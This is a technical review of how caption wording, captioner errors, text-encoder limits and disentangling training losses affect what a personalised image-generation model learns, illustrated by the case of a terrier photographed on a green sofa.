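How much an owner gains from these captions depends on her photographs. When the reference images contained few unwanted objects and showed the subject in varied settings, DreamBooth worked well with either kind of caption. With a single reference image, SID improved text alignment and NSD on average but not SA. Kim, Park and Rhee suspect that the models trained with plain captions copied the subject too closely, including its pose, which inflated their SA scores.

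### Masks, negative prompts and open mouths

Two other remedies work without new photographs. A negative prompt lists things to keep out of a picture, and the generator steers away from them while it removes the noise. A segmentation mask can blank out everything except the subject before training.

Kim, Park and Rhee compared both with SID, mainly through example images. The negative prompt "sitting on the fluffy blanket and green couch" did not reliably keep the couch out of images of the dog. They conclude that severe entanglement is hard to undo at generation time, after training has associated the couch with [v].

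Masks removed the surroundings, but the resulting models were poor at changing the subject's pose or drawing an elaborate background. The researchers suggest that training on subjects against plain black may have caused the trouble with backgrounds. Masking out the blueberries in a bowl left strange artefacts in the generated bowls.

SID has a weakness with facial expressions. If the reference photographs showed a dog with its mouth wide open, models trained with SID often kept the mouth open when the prompt called for a different expression. The captioner had treated the expression as part of the dog and left it out of the caption. When the researchers added "a joyful and open-mouthed expression" to the caption by hand, the generated expression matched the prompt.

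An instruction to describe everything except the dog therefore leaves too much out of the captions. An open mouth, a posture, a summer haircut and a layer of mud are all part of the dog in the photograph, but the owner may not want them in every generated picture. Only the owner can decide which of these details the captions should name.

### Detailed captions on other base models

Lee and colleagues make a similar recommendation in their paper on Direct Consistency Optimization, a modified training loss. They compare the compact DreamBooth caption with a comprehensive one that also describes the background, style and other visible attributes. They used Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor to the models in the SID tests. When the prompt placed a dog on a lake, the model trained with compact captions showed it sitting on a couch, while the model trained with comprehensive captions showed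 it on the lake.

This comparison consists of example images, without scores for the captions alone. Lee and colleagues found that comprehensive captions improved every method they tried, and then used them throughout. Their tables therefore compare training losses and cannot be used to measure what the captions contributed.

Their definition of a comprehensive caption includes a description of the subject, which seems to contradict SID. In practice, their captions can describe the subject briefly. The caption for a picture of an otter mentions the wooden log, the forest behind it and the close-up framing, but calls the animal only "otter". They also stopped using a rare trigger token, because a popular choice, "sks", had put guns into some of their pictures. Instead, they added and trained a new token that started with the meaning of the class noun.

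Comprehensive captions did not stop overfitting. Ordinary DreamBooth trained with them could change a subject's background but had trouble with new outfits and artistic styles, partly because it had overfitted to the photographic look of the references. With the same captions, halving the number of training steps raised its text score from 0.754 to 0.842 but lowered subject similarity.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Stencil*, made another visual comparison, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. GPT-4o wrote a caption for each reference image. The model produced more varied pictures and overfitted less when trained on detailed captions than on concise ones. They argue that a caption with too little detail lets the model bind the subject's words to the background as well.

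*Stencil* as a whole scored 0.671 on DINO and 0.328 on CLIP-T, against 0.668 and 0.305 for DreamBooth. But Chen and colleagues also restricted the loss to the subject's region and used a second, larger model during generation, so the higher CLIP-T score doesn't show that detailed captions helped. The SID experiments remain the best measurements of the rule, but they used a base model that few people would choose today.

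### Leaving a style unnamed

If a user wants the model to learn a style, the captions should describe the content of the pictures but not the style. The model then learns to associate the style with the trigger token.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] Training*, a guide to fine-tuning one of the company's open models, advises users to "describe everything visible except the style/concept you want to teach". The company's worked example, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] Training Example*, uses 27 illustrations with a painterly look. The caption for a picture of a scorpion starts with the trigger token and then gives the camera angle, the position of the pincers and tail, and the rock underneath. The company deliberately left out the brushstrokes, a red highlight and the solid black background.

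Deciding what to name takes a lot of judgement, as the black background shows. A caption for a photograph of a dog would normally mention a plain backdrop. Black Forest Labs counted the black background as part of the style and left it out of the captions, so a model trained on them may well draw dark backgrounds whenever a prompt contains the trigger. The guide includes no comparison with captions that contain the style words.

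*Virtual Urbanism* (2026), a study of the visual identity of Tokyo's streets, used a similar method. The researchers wrote captions by hand and refined them with ChatGPT. They named features they wanted to control later, such as the viewpoint and the scale of buildings, and avoided style labels such as "Gothic". Such a label would have brought in whatever the base model already associated with the word, but the researchers wanted the model to learn the style from the pictures.

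Captions work better for style when the content also varies. *Compressing Image Style Training into a Single Model Forward* (2026) describes a network that predicts a style LoRA directly from reference images. Each training example pairs reference images with a target image that has the same style but different content, and the prompt describes only the target. Copying an object from the references would therefore increase the loss.

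A user with one picture in the desired style has no such variation. When Lee and colleagues trained ordinary DreamBooth on one style image at a time, with captions that thoroughly described its content, the model still carried a girl's clothes, a dog and the leaves of a flower into unrelated pictures.

### One photograph, three captions

Suppose the owner photographs the terrier on a grey kitchen floor beside a steel bowl. The dog sits with its mouth open and wears a red woven collar with a round brass tag. She uses a harsh flash and old film, which give the picture coarse grain and a green tint. The right caption depends on what she wants to teach the model.

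| Target feature | Training caption | Left undescribed |
|---|---|---|
| The dog | a grainy, green-tinted flash photo of [v] dog sitting with its mouth open on a grey kitchen floor beside a steel bowl, wearing a red woven collar with a round brass tag | coat, white ear, build |
| The collar | a grainy, green-tinted flash photo of a brown terrier with one white ear, sitting with its mouth open on a grey kitchen floor beside a steel bowl, wearing [v] collar | colour, weave, tag |
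| The photographic style | a photo in [v] style of a brown terrier with one white ear, sitting with its mouth open on a grey kitchen floor beside a steel bowl, wearing a red woven collar with a round brass tag | flash, grain, green tint |

The three captions contain nearly the same facts. They differ in where the trigger token appears, and each leaves out the description of its target. No program could choose between them from the photograph alone, because the photograph is the same in all three cases.

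The collar caption is the least reliable of the three. "A brown terrier with one white ear" fits many dogs, so whatever makes this one recognisable can still end up in [v]. If the owner wants the model to learn the collar, photographing it on another dog for some of the pictures would help.

### Conflicting advice from practitioners

People who train LoRAs as a hobby or a business have developed captioning rules of their own, and these appear to contradict each other. Three common ones would have the following effects on the four photographs with the sofa, if features attach to words in the way described above:

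| Advice | Caption for the terrier | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Omit features that never change | a photo of [v] dog, evening light | the white ear and the sofa both attach to [v] |
| Repeat features that later prompts should control | a photo of [v] dog with a white ear on a green sofa | the ear and the sofa attach partly to their own words |
| Write no caption beyond the trigger | [v] | everything the pictures share can attach to [v] |

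The first rule is usually sound for the target. In *Captions vs. No-Captions*, a 2024 article about the FLUX model, the hobbyist CrasH gives the example of a game character, Aerith. The caption describes her expression, the camera angle and the mural behind her, but leaves out her hair and outfit so that they bind to her name. But the sofa also never changes, and omitting it caused the owner's problem.

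Advice to repeat features comes from guides such as *Enhancing Image Model Dreambooth Training Through Effective Captioning*, which is about Stable Diffusion XL. It recommends using the same word across many captions if later prompts should be able to call up that feature, but warns that the feature may then fail to appear when a prompt leaves the word out. Kim, Park and Rhee measured this effect when they described the subject. Both rules rest on the same mechanism, and the choice depends on whether the owner wants a feature in every picture or only on request. She should leave the dog's white ear out of the captions because it belongs in every picture, but a collar that the dog sometimes wears is worth naming each time.

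Koh, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Let Triggers Control*, provide measurements on newer models. They trained LoRAs for four public figures and two cartoon characters, with 50 pictures each, on several base models that included FLUX and Qwen-Image. Their complaint was that a trigger token often fails to produce the right person on its own, because words such as "male" accompany it in so many captions that part of the identity attaches to them. Their remedy randomly deletes words from the captions during training. The probability of deleting a word $w$ is

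$$p_{\text{drop}}(w) = p_{\min} + (p_{\max} - p_{\min})\,\sigma\big(\alpha\,[r(w) - c]\big)$$

where $r(w)$ is the share of the trigger's captions that contain $w$. The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, most steeply where $r(w)$ equals $c$, and $\alpha$ sets how steep the rise is. The program never deletes the trigger. In a scheduled version, training starts with complete captions and the deletions become more frequent later.

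On FLUX, the scheduled version raised the DINO score for five of the six subjects and the average from 0.726 to 0.761. The evidence for Qwen-Image is weaker. Four of its six scheduled scores match the FLUX scores to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error. The unscheduled version averaged 0.728 on Qwen-Image, slightly below the 0.732 for complete captions.

These results support leaving a subject's permanent features out of its captions, but not leaving out everything that stays constant. In the owner's captions, "white ear" and "green sofa" would both have $r(w) = 1$, so the program would delete both at the highest rate, and the model would again learn the sofa as part of [v]. Koh and colleagues used pictures with varied backgrounds, which kept this risk low. DINO also compares whole images, so a copied sofa would raise the score.

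Some commercial advice is the opposite. Scenario's *Advanced Captioning*, a help page for an image-generation service, recommends starting each FLUX 2 caption with a detailed description of the character's or product's features to improve fidelity. The page gives no measurements. The advice could still work for users who paste the same description into every later prompt, since the prompt would then contain the words the model had learned to associate with those features.

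Long descriptions in prompts have a drawback, though. *FreeCus* (2025) examined a training-free method that adds a description of the subject at generation time. Unfiltered descriptions from a captioner made the subject slightly more similar to the reference, but filtered ones gave the prompt more control over the rest of the picture.

The case for omitting captions is strongest for styles. CrasH trained four FLUX LoRAs on the same 20 screenshots from the animated series *Fullmetal Alchemist*, for 4,000 steps each, and changed only the text. With the trigger alone, the style came through well on women but unreliably on men. Very short captions produced brick walls, copied from the screenshots, behind many of the figures. Lists of tags removed the walls but produced more badly drawn hands. Full sentences gave the quickest and most consistent results. The style was visible by step 500, stable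 by about step 2,000, and worked better on men, but the model was overfitting by step 3,500.

CrasH had expected captions to be unnecessary but changed his mind. He found that they did little to bring the style itself closer to the original, but they helped the model apply the style to subjects that the screenshots rarely showed. The comparison used one training run per caption type, judged by eye on seven prompts, so a difference such as the badly drawn hands could be chance.

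Current guides mostly agree with his conclusion for small sets. Amazon's AWS guide to training FLUX.2 [klein] recommends writing a caption for each image, although its script falls back on one shared prompt if the user supplies none. Scenario considers captions optional for a style only when the set is large and diverse, because the variety of the pictures then separates the style from any one subject. Four photographs of a terrier on one sofa lack that variety, so every caption needs to mention the sofa.

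## What captions cannot carry

Naming the sofa in every caption helps only if the words reach the part of the network that generates the image. Suppose the owner also wants to keep the dog's woven collar and its engraved brass tag out of [v]. A captioner has to notice the tag and describe it correctly, in a language that may have no word for the engraving. The text encoder then has to turn the full description into vectors, and the base model has to connect those vectors with roughly the right pixels. Any detail lost during these steps is left for [v] to encode.

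It is welcome for captions to leave out some details of the target feature, because the reason to fine-tune is to capture details that words cannot describe, such as the pattern on Gal and colleagues' teapot. The damage occurs when captions leave out the unwanted features.

Most of the evidence concerns general image generators, which researchers trained or tuned on thousands to millions of captioned images to follow all kinds of prompts. These experiments did not test a trigger token trained on a handful of photographs, so their findings apply to the terrier example only where the same mechanism operates.

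### What the captioner misses or invents

Brack, Katakol and colleagues ran three captioners on the same web images in *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model* (2025). One image showed a small grey bird with an orange throat. The smallest captioner described the bird's eye and beak as orange, while the largest described the throat as orange.

Some captioning failures persist when the model is run again. Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)*, captioned 19 million images with LLaVA-Next. On crowded pictures, the model sometimes repeated a phrase such as "a blue bag" until the caption ended. A second run repaired only 122 of 17,320 defective captions. The researchers could discard the rest, but an owner with four photographs would have to write the missing caption herself.

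Omissions and errors do different amounts of harm. Cheng, Patel and Yang (2024), in *Precision or Recall?*, started from about 8,000 images with detailed human captions. They varied completeness by adding descriptions of up to three regions of each image, and accuracy by having a language model corrupt some of the sentences. They then trained a LoRA on each version and scored how well the results combined objects, attributes and positions:

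| Sentences left correct | Main caption only | With three region descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.238 | 0.300 |
| 50% | 0.283 | 0.324 |
| 100% | 0.320 | 0.347 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more than completeness. A short correct caption beat a long one with every sentence corrupted. But a long caption with half its sentences corrupted did about as well as the short correct one, probably because the corrupted sentences were still mostly true.

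Caption errors are likely to do more harm in a small set. Among 8,000 captions, correct uses of a colour word outweigh a single wrong one. But a captioner that mistakes the brass tag for a bell may do so in all four of the owner's photographs, leaving no correct caption to offset the error. The owner can, however, check four captions in a minute.

A better captioner also produces a better generator. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*, a report on a fully open generator, compared five captioners from the Qwen family on the same images and found that the choice substantially affected how well the trained model followed prompts. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on another open generator, warns that mid-sized captioners miscount objects, invent attributes and misjudge positions, and that the generator inherits these mistakes. The report gives no measurements of this effect. Its developers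 tested captioners separately on counting, spatial relations, style and other aspects, used the best one for each, and used specialised models or human experts where most captioners failed.

Shrinking images before captioning them saves compute in large-scale training, but it is a poor choice for personalised fine-tuning. Brack and colleagues shrank images to 256 pixels and found almost no loss in the trained model. At that size, however, a brass tag may cover only a few pixels, and captioning four photographs at full resolution takes almost no compute.

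### What the text encoder passes on

The CLIP text encoders in early versions of Stable Diffusion read at most 77 tokens and ignore the rest. The main captions in Cheng and colleagues' data averaged 55 tokens, but adding a description of one region raised the average to 91. They therefore used a generator with a T5 encoder, which reads up to 512.

Training the denoiser cannot recover what the encoder has dropped. If two captions $y_1$ and $y_2$ differ only after the cut-off, the encoder $\tau$ produces the same vectors for both, so the network makes the same prediction whatever its weights $\theta$ are:

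$$\tau(y_1) = \tau(y_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y_1)) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y_2)) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

A caption that describes the room at length and mentions the collar last could therefore have the same effect as one that omits the collar. With a CLIP-based model, it is safest to mention unwanted features near the start of the caption.

The order of a caption's parts matters much less when the whole caption fits in the text encoder. Merchant and colleagues wrote captions that described subject, setting, aesthetics and camera, always in that order. They fine-tuned PixArt-Σ and Stable Diffusion 2 on these captions and, separately, on copies with the parts shuffled. Stable Diffusion 2 uses a CLIP encoder, so they added a T5 encoder to make the captions fit. A question-answering model then estimated how well each image matched its caption. PixArt-Σ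 scored 0.863 with the fixed order and 0.856 with the shuffled one, while Stable Diffusion 2 scored 0.828 and 0.812. In shorter runs of 300 steps, the gap never exceeded 0.003 and was once zero.

The four-part template may be more useful to the owner as a checklist. She can reduce the subject part to "[v] dog lying down" and fill in the other three, while someone teaching a style would leave the aesthetics part blank. Merchant and colleagues found that their captioner left out either the aesthetics or the camera unless they asked for each separately, so a caption produced by a single request to describe the picture may omit a colour tint or an unusual angle.

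Text that fits within the limit can still lose detail if the encoder gives different descriptions similar vectors. Zeng and colleagues compared encoders in otherwise identical generator designs, and the best, from the T5Gemma family, outperformed a recent CLIP-type encoder. But some of an encoder's apparent weakness comes from its connection to the generator. Replacing the small adapter that connects them with a larger one, without changing the encoder, raised the score on DPG-Bench, a test with long prompts, from 84.7 to 86.3, and the score on a test of drawing long texts in images from 0.211 to 0.414.

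The evidence on encoder size is mixed. *Boogu-Image-0.1* reports that the score on the GenEval benchmark rose from 0.603 to 0.648 as the encoder grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, but Zeng and colleagues found that larger encoders were not necessarily better. *Boogu-Image-0.1* also describes GenEval as a poor guide to quality, since one configuration of the model scored 0.92 on it and the stronger released version scored 0.85.

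Newer encoders accept captions longer than 77 tokens, so a caption can describe the sofa, blanket and collar in full. The description still doesn't indicate which of those features the owner wants to keep.

### From the word to the pixels

Even when the encoder preserves a word, the model may fail to draw what the word describes. *Boogu-Image-0.1* measured this with Chinese characters by counting how often each one appeared in the training images. The model reliably drew characters that appeared at least 300 times, and accuracy fell sharply for rarer ones. Similarly, the owner can copy an inscription on the tag exactly into every caption, but if the base model cannot draw those characters, naming them will not keep them out of [v].

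Captions can describe a photograph's defects more effectively if the base model has learned words for them. Many developers filter out blurred, noisy or watermarked images before training. The Boogu team kept some of them and described the defects in the captions, so that the model would learn what terms like "motion blur" and "overexposed" look like. The report shows examples but does not compare this approach with filtering. If the method works, "harsh flash" or "digital noise" in the owner's captions would account for more of the picture with a model trained this way than with one that had rarely seen those terms.

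### Length and detail

Researchers often use caption length as a measure of detail. Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Caption Detailness for Data-Efficient Text-to-Image Generation*, replaced it with two quantities. Image coverage is the share of the picture's area that the objects named in the caption occupy. Object detail is the average number of attributes and relations that the caption gives per object:

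$$\mathrm{ICR} = \frac{\mathrm{Area}\big(\bigcup_j s_j\big)}{\mathrm{Area}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{AOD} = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{j \in O}\big(D_R(j) + D_A(j)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $O$ is the set of named objects and $s_j$ is the region that object $j$ fills. $D_R$ and $D_A$ count the object's relations and attributes. "A dog lies on a sofa" names two objects and one relation, so its object detail is 0.5. "A dog lies on a green velvet sofa" adds two attributes, which raises object detail to 1.5 and leaves coverage unchanged.

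Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on 113,162 captioned photographs and on subsets of 20,000 that they selected in different ways. They checked accuracy with a model that scores how well a caption matches its image. Their final method kept the best-matching captions, then ranked them by coverage multiplied by object detail, divided by length.

| Captions selected by | Coverage | Object detail | DPG-Bench score |
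|---|---|---|---|
| No selection, full set | 76.8% | 2.19 | 73.18 |
| Chance | 76.7% | 2.18 | 74.78 |
| Length | 73.4% | 2.08 | 75.61 |
| Coverage and object detail, no accuracy check | 92.7% | 2.92 | 74.52 |
| Match with the image alone | 74.9% | 2.23 | 75.98 |
| Match, then coverage and detail relative to length | 84.1% | 2.36 | 76.28 |

The longest captions covered less of the image and described its objects in less detail than average. Selecting captions for coverage and detail without checking accuracy did slightly worse than chance. Wang and colleagues found that the most detailed captions tended to match their images less well. Most of the final method's advantage over chance comes from accuracy, since adding coverage and detail raised the score by only 0.30.

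The size of these effects is uncertain. A random subset beat the full set, which the researchers attribute to noisy captions. But a random subset should contain the same share of noise, so training length may have contributed to the result.

In a more controlled test, they removed objects or details from the captions and rewrote what remained. Raising coverage from a fifth of the original level to all of it increased the DPG-Bench score from 68.1 to 73.2, and raising object detail had a similar effect. About half of each gain came in the last step, when they switched from the rewritten captions to the originals, so the change in wording may have contributed.

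The warning about length should hold for four photographs, because padding explains nothing however many images there are. The two measures need adjusting, though. Coverage measures area, so a caption that names the sofa can score well even if it omits the tag. Object detail is an average over everything in the picture, but the owner wants a high value for the sofa and the collar and a value near zero for the dog.

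### Long captions and short prompts

Brack and colleagues continued training Stable Diffusion 1.1 on a million images, changing only the captions between runs. They tested each model on more than 1,000 prompts, each written at four lengths. Dense captions of up to 60 words made the model follow prompts better than the original web captions did, but its pictures were less attractive and more alike. Short prompts often produced plain grey backgrounds. The researchers suggest that a model trained on captions that describe everything fills in whatever a prompt leaves out with the most generic option.

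Giving each image a caption of random length removed most of this drawback. On GenAI-Bench, a separate test of prompt following, web captions scored 0.602, dense captions 0.658 and random lengths 0.650. Having the captioner write as a photographer, a biologist or one of 18 other characters lowered the score to 0.631.

Zeng and colleagues found a larger mismatch between long captions and short prompts. On GenEval's short prompts, a model trained only on long captions scored 0.17, while one trained only on short captions scored 0.47. Repeating each prompt twelve times raised the long-caption model's score to 0.49, although repetition adds no information. When a language model expanded the prompts into paragraphs, the long-caption model scored 0.73 and the short-caption model 0.60. Zeng's group therefore kept only long captions and rewrote prompts at generation time, whereas Brack's group recommends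 mixing caption lengths.

Mixing caption lengths could bring the sofa back into generated images of the terrier. The very short captions in Brack and colleagues' examples keep the main subject but drop much of the setting. For example, a warrior in front of snowy mountains becomes "Woman in red wielding sword". The same captioner might reduce one of the owner's photographs to "[v] dog lying down", and training with that caption would leave the model only [v] and the dog's posture to associate with the sofa. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) suggests getting round the token limit by training on an image several times with a different part of its description each time, which has the same drawback. An owner who wants both short and long captions should name the unwanted objects in all of them, as in "[v] dog, green sofa, red collar". Writing later prompts in about as much detail as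 the captions is a safer way to avoid a mismatch between the two.

General models tolerate surprisingly small training sets, but not sets as small as the owner's. The supplement to *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model* reports that prompt following declined only when the set shrank below 5,000 image-caption pairs, with total training held constant. At that size the model saw each image about 200 times, close to the 250 in her run. The difference is that the 5,000 images were more varied, because the researchers had sorted the full set into about 1,400 clusters of similar images and sampled from every cluster.

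### When the caption also describes the target

Captions used to train a general model should describe everything in the image, because users put whatever they want to see into the prompt. But the terrier's owner wants to type "[v] dog on a beach" and get the white ear without asking for it.

A simplified calculation shows why a longer caption can work against her. Suppose a feature needs a total contribution of 1 to appear correctly, and the base model already supplies $w$ when the caption names it. Training has to supply the rest, with $a$ coming from [v] and $b$ from a new meaning of the descriptive words. If the contributions add up, the loss is

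$$(1 - w - a - b)^2$$

The loss depends only on the sum of $a$ and $b$. If both start at zero and learn at the same rate, they receive identical updates and end at

$$a = b = \frac{1 - w}{2}$$

If the caption omits the feature, only [v] can supply it, and $a = 1$. If the base model draws a green sofa fairly well from its name, with $w = 0.8$, naming the sofa in the caption cuts the share stored in [v] from 1 to 0.1. For the terrier's particular white ear, $w$ might be 0.4. Describing the ear then leaves 0.3 in [v], and a later prompt without the description recovers only that share. An incorrect caption such as "blue sofa" supplies none of the green, so $w = 0$ for the colour and half of the green stays in [v].

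Real networks do not add contributions this simply, and the split need not be equal. But the calculation agrees with the direction of Kim, Park and Rhee's result, in which describing the subject as well as its surroundings reduced likeness to the subject. It also explains why an instruction such as "describe the image in detail", which suits general training, is risky in personalised fine-tuning.

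One experiment in *Boogu-Image-0.1* comes close to personalised fine-tuning. The developers mixed 170 photographs of a volunteer, with his name in the captions, into a training set of 12.6 million images. His face became fully recognisable after the model had seen him about 4,500 times with captions in the same language as the test prompt. That count probably doesn't apply to a LoRA trained on one subject alone, where no other images compete for the same weights. The sample pictures also all come from one long prompt that gives his name and mentions his black hair and silver-framed glasses, so they don't show how much of his appearance the name alone would produce.

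## Training objectives that separate the target from everything else

Captions keep the sofa out of [v] only as far as words can describe it. Other methods change the training objective to rely less on the captions. Some compare the reference images with one another and store whatever differs between them in separate vectors. Others limit how far training can move the model from the base model. The user no longer has to describe every unwanted feature, but each method relies on its own assumption about which features the user wants.

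### A separate vector for each photograph

In ordinary DreamBooth training, every reference image has the same short caption, so the trigger token has to account for everything the images contain. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DisenBooth*, gave the model a second source of information. They paired each image with two vectors. All images share $f_s$, the text vector for "a [v] dog", while a small network computes $f_i$ from image $i$ alone. The model receives the sum of the two as it predicts the noise:

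$$L_1 = \sum_i \lVert \epsilon_i - \epsilon_\theta(z_t^{(i)}, t, f_s + f_i)\rVert_2^2$$

If the owner photographs her terrier in four places, $f_i$ can store the beach or the kitchen, which leaves $f_s$ to store what the photographs have in common. When she generates new pictures, she uses only $f_s$.

This loss does not stop $f_i$ from storing the dog as well, which would leave $f_s$ with nothing useful. Chen and colleagues added two terms to prevent this. The first trains the model to restore each image from $f_s$ alone, at a hundredth of the normal weight. The second reduces the cosine similarity between $f_s$ and $f_i$. Both are weak safeguards. The first is ordinary DreamBooth training at a low weight, so it also encourages $f_s$ to store the background. The second can make the vectors less similar without removing the dog from $f_i$, because two vectors can point in different directions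 and still both make the model draw a dog.

The researchers tested the terms on half of DreamBench, the set of subjects and prompts from the original DreamBooth experiments. Removing both terms lowered the DINO score only from 0.693 to 0.683 and left CLIP-T at 0.331.

The separate vectors seem to matter more. On all of DreamBench, DisenBooth scored higher than DreamBooth on CLIP-T (0.330 against 0.319) but slightly lower on DINO (0.675 against 0.685). When 40 people ranked four methods by how well they preserved the subject, DisenBooth's average rank was 1.37 and DreamBooth's was 2.20. Copied backgrounds probably account for DreamBooth's higher DINO score.

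### The exclusion loss

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptPrism*, check how the extra vectors affect the model's predictions, whatever direction the vectors point in. They define the target concept as whatever all the reference images share, and an image's residual concept as everything else in it. A single target token represents the shared part. Each image also has its own residual token, which consists of eight vectors by default. For image $i$, the model receives the text $c^{(i)}$, "[target] with [residual $i$]", and the reconstruction loss is the usual denoising loss under that text:

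$$L_{\text{rec}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,w_t\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t^{(i)}, t, \tau(c^{(i)})) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $w_t$ is a weight that depends on the noise level. A second term, the exclusion loss, keeps the dog out of the residual tokens:

$$L_{\text{excl}} = \mathbb{E}_{i,\,j \neq i,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,w_t\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t^{(j)}, t, \tau(r^{(i)})) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t^{(j)}, t, \varnothing) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

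The text $r^{(i)}$ contains only the residual token of photograph $i$, and $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt. The program adds noise to photograph $j$ and has the network predict that noise twice, once with the residual token of a different photograph and once with the empty prompt. The loss is the squared difference between the two predictions.

The method depends on this mismatch between token and image. No mask or word marks where the terrier is, so the program uses the other photographs, which all show the terrier, as a stand-in for it. If the beach photograph's residual token contained the terrier, it would change the prediction for the kitchen photograph, and the loss would rise. Testing the token on the beach photograph itself would not work, because the token should change that prediction by supplying the beach.

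Kim and colleagues derive the formula from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A residual token carries no information about image $j$ if one denoising step has the same distribution with the token as without any text. Both distributions are Gaussian with the same variance, so their divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their means. Each mean depends on the noisy image and the predicted noise. The noisy image is the same in both, so it cancels out and leaves the difference between the two noise predictions, multiplied by a constant that $w_t$ absorbs.

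The full objective is $L_{\text{rec}} + \beta L_{\text{excl}}$, with $\beta = 0.05$. As the residual tokens lose information about the dog, the target token has to supply it, or the reconstruction loss stays high.

The penalty also affects features that belong in the residual tokens. A token for the beach can steer a noisy kitchen photograph towards sand, which changes the prediction and raises the exclusion loss even though the token holds no information about the dog. Raising the penalty weight $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.1 worsened CLIP-T from 0.354 to 0.346. Kim and colleagues explain that too strong a penalty empties the residual tokens of information, so the target token takes on image-specific details again.

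The first stage trains the tokens for 200 steps and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The second stage freezes the tokens and trains a LoRA in the attention layers, using only the reconstruction loss. The residual tokens stay in the text, so the LoRA can associate the beach with them while it learns finer details of the dog. Results were best after 120 steps of this stage. The user then writes prompts with the target token but without the residual tokens. ConceptPrism needs no class noun, so a user can also apply a particular cat's appearance to a wolf.

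### What ConceptPrism gained

The main experiment used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and all of DreamBench, with 3,000 generated images per method. Kim and colleagues masked everything except the subject in the reference images and computed DINO scores with DINOv2, a newer version of the network, so their scores are not comparable with the DINO scores above. Custom Diffusion, one of the methods they compared, trains a new token and part of the cross-attention layers.

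| Method | CLIP-T | DINO | CLIP-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning | 0.377 ± 0.024 | 0.167 ± 0.029 | 0.320 ± 0.030 |
| DreamBooth with LoRA | 0.313 ± 0.030 | 0.182 ± 0.030 | 0.331 ± 0.030 |
| Custom Diffusion | 0.357 ± 0.023 | 0.178 ± 0.032 | 0.341 ± 0.031 |
| DisenBooth | 0.355 ± 0.027 | 0.170 ± 0.035 | 0.324 ± 0.033 |
| ConceptPrism | 0.357 ± 0.025 | 0.210 ± 0.035 | 0.353 ± 0.032 |

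ConceptPrism scored 0.044 higher than DreamBooth with LoRA on CLIP-T and 0.028 higher on DINO. The spreads are about 0.03, so only the CLIP-T gain is clearly larger. The researchers repeated each experiment with four random seeds but do not explain what the spread measures. If it mostly reflects differences between subjects, a subject-by-subject comparison, which they do not report, could still show a consistent gain, because every method used the same subjects.

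DisenBooth's DINO score is also surprisingly low, barely above that of the model without fine-tuning. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the same base model scored 0.362 without fine-tuning and 0.675 with DisenBooth. They trained DisenBooth for about 3,000 steps, while Kim and colleagues stopped at 1,000. Part of ConceptPrism's lead may therefore come from undertrained competitors, although the two experiments also measured DINO differently.

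A further test added the parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | CLIP-T | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Target token only | 0.345 | 0.197 |
| With residual tokens | 0.358 | 0.183 |
| With residual tokens and exclusion loss | 0.354 | 0.207 |
| With residual tokens that start from image descriptions | 0.357 | 0.210 |

The results fit the explanation. Adding residual tokens improved prompt following but reduced likeness to the subject, because the new tokens absorbed part of the subject's appearance. The exclusion loss restored that likeness with little loss of prompt following. But the version with only a target token also beat DreamBooth with LoRA on both scores, accounting for about three quarters of the CLIP-T gain and half of the DINO gain. Those parts of the gains must come from other differences, such as training the token before the weights or the much shorter fine-tuning stage.

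The exclusion loss applies only to the residual tokens, and no other term stops the target token from storing a background. The target token's small size may be the main limit on how much it can store. Lengthening it from one vector to eight raised the DINO score from 0.210 to 0.220 but lowered the CLIP-T score from 0.357 to 0.325.

ConceptPrism also runs on newer architectures. On a compressed version of FLUX.1, it scored 0.362 on CLIP-T and 0.213 on DINO. OminiControl and SynCD instead take a reference image at generation time. OminiControl scored lower on both metrics, at 0.346 and 0.174, while SynCD scored much higher on DINO, at 0.269, but only 0.300 on CLIP-T. Training took about eight minutes per subject for ConceptPrism on an H100 data-centre GPU.

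### The orange background

ConceptPrism assumes that whatever the reference images share is what the user wants. Kim and colleagues tested a case where that assumption is wrong, using reference images of a dog that all had an orange background. The target token learned the background along with the dog. When they added one image with a different background, the token no longer encoded the orange.

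The exclusion loss makes the first result likely. If one image's residual token encodes the orange background, it changes the prediction for every other orange image, so training removes the orange from that token. The reconstruction loss still requires an orange background, and only the target token is left to supply it. The same would happen to the green sofa in the terrier owner's first four photographs. Even if the residual tokens start from a description that mentions the sofa, the exclusion loss will remove it from them, and the target token will learn the sofa she wants to keep separate from her dog.

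Kim and colleagues credit the exclusion loss with the improvement from the added image, but the reconstruction loss must contribute too, because a target token that stores orange makes that image harder to reconstruct. If all the images shared one caption, the orange would only become less frequent. With residual tokens, it can attach to the tokens of the orange images, as a collar can attach to the words "red collar".

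This is direct evidence that a single counterexample image can work, but it comes only from example pictures of one dog. The researchers did not count how often the orange returned, and they did not test sets with several shared features or with a much larger majority of orange images.

A mask can separate a shared background from the subject without a counterexample. *Decoupled Textual Embeddings for Customized Image Generation* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023) introduces DETEX, which trains with captions such as "photo of a [V] dog with [P] pose in [B] background". The word [V] is the same for every image, while small networks compute [P] and [B] from each image separately. An extra loss term directs the attention of [P] inside a subject mask and that of [B] outside it. In half the training steps, DETEX also blanks out the background and drops the background phrase from the caption.

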